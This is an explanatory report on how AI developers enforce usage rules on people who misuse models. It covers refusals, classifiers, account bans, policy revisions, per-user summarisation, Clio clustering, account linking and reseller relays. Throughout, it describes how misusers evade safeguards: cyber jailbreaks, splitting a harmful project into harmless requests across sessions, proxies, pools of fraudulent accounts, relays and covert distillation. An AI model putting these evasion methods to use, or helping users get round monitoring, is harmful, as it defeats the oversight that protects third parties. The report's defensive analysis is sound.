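# Scaling Trust-and-Safety Enforcement When AI Models Gain Hazardous Capabilities

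## What enforcement adds to model refusals and filters

Trust and safety is the work of keeping people from using a service to cause harm, and the term also covers the staff who do that work and the systems they use. At an AI company, these staff write the rules on what users may not do with a model, look for people who break them, investigate serious cases, close accounts and sometimes report users to the police. An AI company can be a developer, which trains models, a provider, which serves models to users whether or not it trained them, or both, as OpenAI and Anthropic are.

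Much enforcement work concerns familiar abuses such as spam, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, but newer models have added rarer and more dangerous cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

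### Refusals, filters and enforcement

Developers layer their protections against misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which means finding abusive users and cutting them off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, which also includes limiting access to the most dangerous abilities to vetted users.

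In refusal training, the developer trains the model before release on harmful requests, including disguised ones, until it declines them. The results have improved quickly. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that testers design to get around a refusal), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These prompts are hard by design, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and a user who meets a refusal can rephrase and try again.

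Classifiers work during the conversation. A classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model, that scores a message, conversation or account for likely abuse. People often call it a filter when it blocks messages. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each detecting one kind of harm. If one of them detects a probable request for malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. These systems have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so each check must use little compute.

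Enforcement targets the person behind the messages. Staff look at what a user has done over time and then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Account-level enforcement means judging the whole pattern of activity, including other accounts the same person controls. It is slower than a filter and often comes after the model has already answered.

### A harmful project in harmless pieces

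Bengio and colleagues use a car example to illustrate the weakness of checking messages one at a time. In one conversation, a user asks how to reach the ignition switch in a car that starts with a key. In another, the same user asks which wires in such a switch have to touch to start the engine. The owner of an old car might ask either question, but the two answers together are instructions for hot-wiring. Unless the provider carries information between conversations, the model answering the second question has no record of the first.

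Suppose a user wants to break into a company's network. Over two weeks, he asks how a certain login system works, gets help with a script that checks which servers respond, has the model debug a file-transfer tool, and asks it to tidy up an email that reads like a notice from an IT department. Systems administrators make the same requests, so a refusal or filter strict enough to stop him would also stop them. A reviewer who can see the full two weeks of activity, and a second account belonging to the same man, can judge much more easily whether he is planning an attack.

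OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, treats users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools as a central part of the risk. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk at the level of the operation or campaign. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the same difficulty with violence, noting that a message can look harmless even when the pattern across conversations does not.

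Enforcement also makes repeated attempts harder, because a banned user has to open a new account, while a user who is only refused can try again from the same one. For biological weapons, OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" together to create friction. It hypothesizes that one answer slipping past a layer matters less because a would-be attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This seems plausible for laboratory work, where each failed experiment produces new questions.

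The hypothesis applies less well to software. In a supervised laboratory test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and it produced a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. That build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so the experts asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. A harmful project of that kind might consist of two instructions and 41 hours of machine time. A reviewer would have very little history to read and not much time to read it, so preventing misuse has to depend more on refusals and real-time blocking in cyber than in biology.

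A ban can also disable a tool the attacker has built. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs to generate code that evades antivirus software. The malware loses that ability once the provider suspends the attacker's account. Suspension doesn't work against an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on his own machines, because he needs no account and no provider can see him.

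Enforcement can restrict an account without banning it. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it switches Astra to a stricter refusal boundary, so the model refuses most of the ambiguous cyber requests it would normally accept. This gives staff an option when the evidence is too weak to justify closing the account.

### From the rule to the improved safeguard

Enforcement starts with a rule and proceeds through detection, review, investigation, a ban, a report to authorities and an improved safeguard. Companies divide this work among teams in different ways. Anthropic's Safeguards group, for example, includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

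Policy staff write the usage policy, the published rules on what users may not do with the model. At Anthropic, they also bring in outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test the rules against difficult prompts. Engineers and data scientists then build the detection systems, which include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reports from users and other outsiders. Any of these sources can produce a flag, a signal that something needs checking. People review flags partly because some are wrong.

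At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and any relevant behaviour over time. They decide whether the user broke a rule, the case needs closer examination, or they can dismiss it. In the network intruder example, a reviewer might see enough to close the account without knowing whether the man works alone.

Threat intelligence investigates who is behind serious abuse, how they work and what else they control. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who take leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, reconstruct the methods and, where the evidence allows, name the actor. OpenAI says that when it bans an account, it may also close the user's other accounts and take steps to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

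Reports to authorities are much rarer. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. Afterwards, investigators share their findings with the people who maintain the safeguards. Anthropic's investigators use theirs to improve classifiers, policies and product features, so that these protect better against anyone who tries the same method again.

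Cases can skip steps or go through them in a different order. A reviewer can close an obvious spam account in one sitting, and an investigation can begin with a tip from another company before any classifier has flagged anything. Some steps also take much longer than others. Software can score a message as it arrives, but a reviewer has to read the history, and an investigator may have to look well beyond it.

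### Capability thresholds and dual use

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Shah and colleagues explain that the developer describes how a person could cause severe harm with a model, identifies the ability this would take, and ties that ability to a score on a set of tests. The developer can argue that a model scoring below the threshold needs no special protection, but has to add safeguards to a model that scores above it and then test whether they work.

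OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels. A model is at High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

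These lines are less clear in practice than on paper. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to a model as a precaution, without firm proof that it had crossed the relevant line. This approach starts the protective work earlier than waiting for proof would.

The thresholds also include little about staffing. Bengio and colleagues summarise the frameworks of twelve developers, and the measures they list include security controls, monitoring, prompt filtering, access limits, red-teaming (trying to break one's own safeguards) and a halt to development. None of the listed measures sets a number of trained reviewers or a deadline for someone to review a flag.

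Those people are more necessary when knowledge or work is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A defender who wants to patch a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it must both find it first. In biology, the knowledge that helps a researcher develop a medicine may also help someone make a weapon. The text of a request often doesn't show whether the person asking intends to help or harm.

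In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its default safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real and how urgent it is. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for authorised defensive work, it completed 92%. The default safeguards therefore withhold a standard tool from most defenders as well as from attackers, and the solution is to decide access by person instead of by message. Enforcement teams then have to verify who the defenders are, and notice if a thief takes over a verified account or an approved user strays outside the approved work. Their workload grows with every organisation that OpenAI admits.

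### The scaling problem

A model release can change what users are able to do within a day, but expanding the staff who enforce the rules takes longer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and a developer can offer a new model to the users it already has. The company then has to find people who can tell a security test from a break-in, train them, and give them procedures for cases nobody has seen before. Hiring alone can continue well past the launch date.

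Astra shows how short the public warning before a release can be. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI declined to give a specific time frame for the broadly available version. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first public warning.

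OpenAI's own staff presumably knew more, and sooner. Even so, most of the changes the company describes in *Path to Astra* are ones that engineers and managers can make quickly: more robust refusals, longer-term monitoring of high-risk users, a delayed release, and advanced cyber features for only a small group of testers. The company also mentions a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for new jailbreaks, but it does not say how many reviewers or investigators it added.

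Preparation before launch works in some cases. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. But the staff already understood this hazard, and much of the remedy was software.

A developer needs more warning before a model becomes hazardous than the lead time for enforcement, which runs from the decision to add capacity to the day it works. If the lead time is longer, the developer must hold the model back, limit who can use it, or release it with too few people to monitor it. Shah and colleagues propose lengthening the warning by forecasting when a model will reach a threshold, then preparing safeguards on that schedule. They also think it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI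 research, which would leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, so they propose giving AI systems a larger share of the safety work.

Deciding how much capacity to add is harder still, because it depends on how much abuse gets past refusals and filters in real use. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on this. Developers vary widely in what they disclose about their safeguards, and outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. They write that monitoring users can help a provider cut off malicious ones, but that some forms of misuse are hard to detect and enforcement can hinder useful safety research. A refusal rate measured in a laboratory doesn't show how many people are attempting misuse, how often they return or how many go unnoticed. A developer hiring for the next release therefore has to guess how many flags there will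 be and what share will need an expert.

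## Writing usage rules for a new hazard

Policy staff turn the results of capability tests, which measure what a model can do, into rules that reviewers can use to judge what a user did. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in network equipment. Staff would work out how someone could use that ability to harm others and ban that conduct. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits users from looking for or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation.

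A chat rarely contains proof of authorisation, so reviewers need a longer internal guideline that explains what counts as evidence and what to do when it is missing. Companies seldom publish these guidelines. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is a public help page with examples for agents, which are systems that let the model carry out tasks by itself. It bars users, for instance, from having an agent install monitoring software without authorisation, or run commands that attempt to exploit a system. A reviewer still has to decide whether to believe a user who claims to have permission.

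Anthropic's newest rule, which bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, leaves even more for the guideline to define. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* points out that Anthropic has not published a full definition of abusive behaviour, and someone inside the company has to decide how many messages make cruelty sustained.

### From the guideline to a consistent decision

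Labelled examples near the line make a guideline usable. For the network rule, staff might write four:

- A student attacks a practice machine that a course provides. Allowed.
- A user looks for flaws in an open-source program on his own laptop. Allowed.
- A user supplies a hospital's network addresses and mentions a testing contract, with no details. Send to a specialist.
- The same user asks how to destroy the hospital's access logs. Violation, because few testing contracts call for destroying the client's records.

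Staff can then give reviewers a fresh batch of cases and check whether they reach the same decisions. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who dismiss nearly everything will usually agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 borderline cases. Both find a violation in 20 and both find none in 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each reviewer finding a violation in 10 that the other does not. They therefore agree on 80% of cases. Each found violations in 30 cases, so they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 20 disagreements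 are probably more useful than the score, since they show where two trained people read the guideline differently.

It makes sense to run this test before training the classifier on the same kind of labels, because the classifier learns to reproduce the labellers' decisions. If half the labellers allow a vague testing contract and half don't, it has no consistent rule to learn.

### What staff can finish before release

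A developer can do most of this work before launch. Staff can draft the rule and the guideline, invent borderline cases, test reviewers on them and train a first classifier. Transcripts from the experts who tested the model are good raw material. But invented cases cover only what the staff thought of. Anthropic had already banned weapons work when people tried to use its models to create guidance and control software for weapons. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports that the company attributes the more detailed weapons rule in its latest policy to those attempts.

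Giving users notice takes time too. Anthropic announced its 2025 revision on 15 August and put it into effect 31 days later, on 15 September. It published the 2026 revision on 8 October, effective 35 days later, on 12 November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model's cyber abilities. If OpenAI had announced a new rule on the day of that warning, with 31 days' notice, the rule would have taken effect four days after the launch.

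Developers have ways around the delay. An existing general prohibition may already cover the new conduct, and a company can apply a more specific reading of it internally before publishing the details. Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports that several of the 2026 changes formalised rules Anthropic was already applying. This is quick, but until the details are published, users cannot read the exact rule that reviewers apply to them, which makes a ban harder to appeal. Real-time filters are easier to change because Anthropic's policy distinguishes a block from a violation, so the company can block a doubtful class of requests while it decides which of them deserve a ban.

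La Opinión reports that Anthropic reviews its policy every year. That seems slow for a hazard that emerges between two model releases, so the internal guideline and the classifier probably have to change more often than the public policy.

### How the published rules have changed

The clearest case of a developer rewriting a rule because of a new ability is the September 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which added a section on hacking, "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". The company announced that version in *Usage policy update* (2025), explaining that its models had become much better at acting as agents. It named Claude Code, its programming agent, and the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, and listed the new risks as abuse at scale, malware and cyberattacks. It also referred to misuse its investigators had reported that March.

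The November 2026 version adds "Without Authorization" to the section's title. The section's banned conduct includes automated tools for compromising many systems at once and hidden remote access through altered firmware (the software built into a device). The section exempts research on one's own systems, work the owner has authorised, and testing within a company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Users whose authorised work triggers the real-time filters can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted access.

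The rules on biological and chemical weapons have also become more specific. The Verge's *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* reported that Anthropic's earlier clause banned work on weapons, explosives and dangerous materials in general, while the 2025 clause named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not highlight this change in its announcement, so the public got no specific reason for it. The company had already added protections to prevent help with such weapons when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about four months before the new wording took effect.

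ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from a site that archives companies' terms, preserves the 2025 wording, which banned users from synthesising or otherwise developing these weapons or their precursors, "including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures". The 2026 version extends the ban to acquiring, testing and planning to deploy them. It also adds a separate clause that bans users from modifying, designing or testing a biological or chemical agent to adjust its lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment or resistance to detection and treatment.

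Under the 2025 wording, a reviewer had to decide whether a project was a weapon or a step towards one, whereas under the separate 2026 clause they only have to recognise that an experiment would change one of the listed properties. A biologist can often tell that from the protocol, but a generalist probably can't, so the more precise rule may require more expensive reviewers.

Infobae lists three reasons for the 2026 revision as a whole: changes in what the models can do, new patterns of misuse over the past year, and a need for clearer examples of how the rules apply to tasks Claude carries out autonomously. Anthropic also added warnings to its list of penalties, which already included throttling (slowing an account down), suspension and termination.

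OpenAI has kept its rules shorter. Its January 2024 usage policies banned developing or using weapons and violating the security of any service or system. The version of 29 October 2025 bans developing, procuring or using weapons, whether conventional or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive, and covers malicious cyber activity in a single phrase. OpenAI said the 2024 change was for clarity and the 2025 change was to create a single set of rules for all its products, and neither explanation mentions a new model ability. A short rule needs less rewriting when a hazard appears, but it leaves more of the detail of what is allowed to internal documents.

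### Toxin research and the regional rule

Biological cases 4 and 5 in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show that the rule used to ban an account may not address the hazard that makes the case worrying. The users were doing toxin research with Claude, and the classifier let their requests through, as Anthropic had designed it to do. Anthropic then banned the accounts for breaking its rule on regional access.

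The classifier's design is understandable because toxin work is dual use. Researchers study toxins to make medicines and antidotes and to keep food safe. A content-based rule sorts requests only by what they contain, so a rule that covers all toxin work also blocks medical researchers.

A rule based on intent would target the right people, but intent is hard to establish because users can lie about it and a reviewer may see only part of a project. The same Anthropic report describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a reviewer who saw only the bounty work would have had good reason to approve it.

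The regional rule depends on who the user is, where they are and who owns their employer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the restriction to legal, regulatory and security risks. In it, Anthropic complains that companies from restricted countries, including China, were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, so it extended the ban to firms more than 50% owned by companies in unsupported regions. The 2026 policy also prohibits helping others get around the restriction. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the company clarified how the restriction applies to firms incorporated, headquartered or controlled in those regions.

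In the toxin cases, this rule gave Anthropic grounds to act without proving what the users intended, which helps when there is little evidence of intent. But a scientist's location is a poor guide to the purpose of an experiment. The rule denies access to harmless laboratories in unsupported regions and lets dangerous ones in supported regions keep it until someone finds a different violation. The bans therefore show that Anthropic could remove the accounts, but they do not show that it had a rule that could identify dangerous toxin work.

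Identity rules also depend on knowing who is using the account. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask individual subscribers to verify their age or identity, though Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that this does not apply to business subscriptions. One group in Anthropic's report stole a company's API key, the credential its software uses to reach the model, and ran further attacks with it for roughly three weeks. Verifying the customer's identity would not have exposed the group, because the account belonged to a legitimate company.

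### Broad rules and lost research

The main argument against broad rules is that they block far more legitimate users than malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with toxins in a month and five of them mean harm. A rule against the whole subject turns away 9,995 legitimate users to stop five, and some of the five will switch to an open-weight model. Researchers who obey the rule, including those working on treatments, lose the tool.

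Broad wording can also ban work that nobody meant to ban. Vaccine developers sometimes weaken a virus, which adjusts its virulence, and a literal reading of the 2026 clause would prohibit that. Anthropic's reviewers presumably don't read it so literally. But the weapons section, unlike the cyber section, has no exception for authorised research, so a cautious university lawyer might advise a laboratory not to use Claude at all.

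Anthropic has acknowledged this kind of problem in its rules on political content. Its policy once banned all lobbying and campaign content because the company did not know how AI-generated material would affect democratic processes. Users told it that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. Business Today reports that the 2026 revision also dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting.

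Starting with broad rules is reasonable when a developer knows little about a risk. The argument is stronger for biological weapons, where a single failure could kill many people and revising the rules afterward would not undo the harm. But narrowing the rules depends on complaints. A political consultant who loses a campaign tool will probably complain, while a doctoral student whose request is refused may change the experiment instead. Anthropic has not published a count of the research its rules prevent, so outsiders can't tell whether the balance it aims for is right.

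Developers mainly reply that researchers blocked by the filters can apply for access. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its cyber one, and OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue to authorised defenders. This works well for an established laboratory with an institutional address and a compliance office, but it is harder for a student, an independent security researcher or a new company with no record to check.

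A developer can also make the filter and the ban differ in breadth. A user loses one answer to a wrong block but the whole account to a wrong ban, so it makes sense to block widely and ban only on stronger evidence. In the toxin cases, Anthropic did roughly the reverse. Its filter was narrow enough to let the research through, while its regional rule was broad enough to remove the researchers whatever they were working on.

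## Detecting abuse across messages and accounts

In the toxin cases, Anthropic acted on where the users were instead of what they wrote. Detection systems use both message content and account data, such as how the user pays and which network they connect from. Content is usually the better guide to the harm someone could do, but account data is often better for showing that one person controls many seemingly unrelated accounts.

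### Scoring single messages

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a classifier that scores individual messages misses harm that only appears across many of them. A user who has Claude click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which makes money from fake clicks on advertisements. Each click looks the same either way. Developers also train classifiers on harms they have already thought of, so an unfamiliar harm may score low.

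Classifiers make mistakes on familiar material too. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit text in translation requests. To find these errors, the researchers had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. This comparison would miss errors that both systems make.

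Investigating one correctly flagged message can reveal wider abuse. Anthropic says that in May 2026 its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Because the application described work at a military research institute, investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to AI models.

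### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real violations:

precision = true flags / (true flags + false flags)

Suppose a hypothetical service has 1.2 billion weekly users, 12,000 of whom (1 in 100,000) attempt serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of them correctly flags 10,800 and misses 1,200. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 1,199,988,000 users, or about 1.2 million people.

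precision = 10,800 / (10,800 + 1,199,988) ≈ 0.9%

For every person attempting misuse, the classifier flags about 111 people who are not. The same classifier would work well for a common offence. If 1 in 100 users sent spam, then at the same error rates it would correctly flag 10.8 million users and wrongly flag about 1.19 million, a precision of 90%. A company might reasonably let software restrict accounts flagged for spam, but not accounts flagged for biological weapons.

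Catching more offenders would barely raise precision, which would still be only 1% if the classifier caught all 12,000. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%, but a stricter cut-off usually lets more offenders through.

A second check on the flagged users can improve precision. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and discards 99% of the false ones. That leaves 9,720 true flags and about 12,000 false ones, a precision of about 45%, but it misses another 1,080 offenders. People still have to review the remaining flags. The improvement also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers that read the same message will probably both flag the same security student, whereas a check on several weeks of his activity is more likely to clear him.

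### Summarising one user's activity

Anthropic developed a method called hierarchical summarization for reading that longer history, and used it to monitor the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. According to Sumers and colleagues, a language model first summarizes each interaction, which consists of one prompt and Claude's answer. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, which the model reduces to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language.

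Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can read them together, usually for one user at a time, and write a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm level, using written definitions and examples, and staff use that level to decide which reports to read.

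For the network intruder described earlier, such a report would summarize two weeks of requests on one page. If the report is worrying, a reviewer then reads the cited prompts and a random sample of the others. The random sample helps because the model may have cited prompts that fit its conclusion.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that reports on whole users are harder to grade. At a 4% failure rate, a report that draws on 300 summaries would include about 12 inaccurate ones. Scattered errors probably matter little when the other 288 summaries show a clear pattern, but much more when the case depends on one or two conversations.

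The method can also catch harms that are not listed in its instructions. The instructions require the model to flag plainly harmful use even if no definition covers it, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions did not mention.

It is less obvious what a system should count once it has the whole history. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's intent, skill and evasion, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). One espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built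 software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. A system that counted suspicious requests would have ranked it among dozens of medium-risk accounts. The study covers only accounts Anthropic had already caught, so it can't show what undetected attackers look like.

### Grouping conversations from many users

Clio, another Anthropic system, looks for patterns across users. Since August 2026 the company has called it Anthropic Insights, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). It works in these steps:

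1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. Another program converts each description of a task into a list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the descriptions into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
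4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. The system arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, which an analyst can browse as a tree or a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put them in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would cost about $490,000, which a large developer could afford to spend regularly.

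The general research version of Clio protects privacy by discarding groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. The safety version keeps small groups because discarding them could hide a ring of ten accounts. Staff can also trace its results to individual accounts, and Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised people.

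Clio's first published successes involved abuse spread across many accounts. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reported that the individual queries did not necessarily break the rules, but that Anthropic's staff traced them to a network of spammers and cut off its access. In another, a large set of accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade text-matching software, but that Clio grouped them by meaning.

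Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for detecting rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it only identifies patterns that many conversations share. Developers therefore have to rely more on classifiers and per-user summaries to detect biological weapons misuse, where one user may be the only threat.

Analysts also have to distrust the titles Clio gives its groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions favour descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly. A model that must name a problem in every conversation will name one even in ordinary conversations, so Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable". At the time of the original Clio paper, the company did not automatically ban accounts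 based only on a Clio group.

### Linking accounts

Banning one account achieves little if its owner has others, so staff look for things the accounts have in common. They may share a payment card, a network address or an unusual prompt, or have been registered within the same hour. In one case, Anthropic found an account created with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. Its operators connected through proxies, which are servers that forward traffic and hide its origin. A group of accounts Anthropic had already banned had used some of the same proxies.

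A feature shared by several accounts is weaker evidence of a link between them when many unrelated people also share it. Suppose 20 fraudulent accounts and 4,980 ordinary customers connect through the same address at a commercial privacy service. Banning everyone at that address would remove 249 ordinary customers for each fraudulent account. If the 20 accounts also use the same payment card and the same unusual prompt, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

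Even a correct link does not show that each account broke a rule. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight contained only ordinary freelance work. The company says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the actor, which presumably included those eight. That makes sense because the group could otherwise have moved the drone project to another account. But if one of the eight had belonged to someone else, nothing in its conversations would have justified the ban, and the owner would have had to challenge a link they probably couldn't see.

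A provider can ask for more evidence before it bans anyone. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported region, and it bans accounts that fail. This gives a wrongly linked customer a way to keep the account, although some legitimate users will not want to hand over identity documents.

### Reseller relays

A reseller relay is a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, hiding the customers' identities. Anthropic reports that relay operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment details, and use credentials stolen from legitimate companies. They sell access to people the provider would refuse. Some also save the conversations and sell them to AI laboratories as training data.

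Relays undermine account-level enforcement because one account no longer corresponds to one person. The account with the random email address was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A per-user summary of that account would mix his work with everyone else's. A relay can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts, so none holds the full history, or send them through a zero-data-retention service, where the provider keeps no content to examine.

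The person who wrote a message may not know that it went to Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company. An analyst who read the engineer's messages without realising that Moonshot had forwarded them might have concluded that the engineer had opened a fraudulent account.

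### A ban that moved the traffic

A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, shows that banning many accounts can achieve little when the operator has others in reserve. Anthropic calls the campaign GTG-16005 and describes it as the largest distillation attack it has measured. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba did it covertly to improve the company's Qwen models.

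Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or fewer than 860 per account on average. A programmer who leaves an AI agent running all day might produce a similar number, so volume alone would have been weak evidence against any one account. The content was more distinctive, because the operators' software added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A repeated instruction can link accounts that share no card or address, until the operators change it.

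The operators used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, they quickly shifted their traffic to the second. Anthropic found that some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers. An investigator who assumed that all requests from an account came from the same company would therefore have blamed Alibaba for its competitors' requests.

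Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation and act against all of its accounts together, instead of banning relay accounts one at a time. This should make it harder for operators to switch to a reserve pool of accounts, but it takes longer, and they keep their access while staff work out which accounts are theirs. Even then, the bans may stop an operator only briefly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

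Anthropic attributes the campaign to Alibaba with high confidence. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind the claim.

### Deception outside the conversation

Even a complete set of conversations might not have been enough to detect the abuse in the dating-app network that Anthropic calls GTG-15001. Anthropic reports that a China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also used real workers, roughly one for every three AI characters, to handle live video calls and other tasks Claude could not do.

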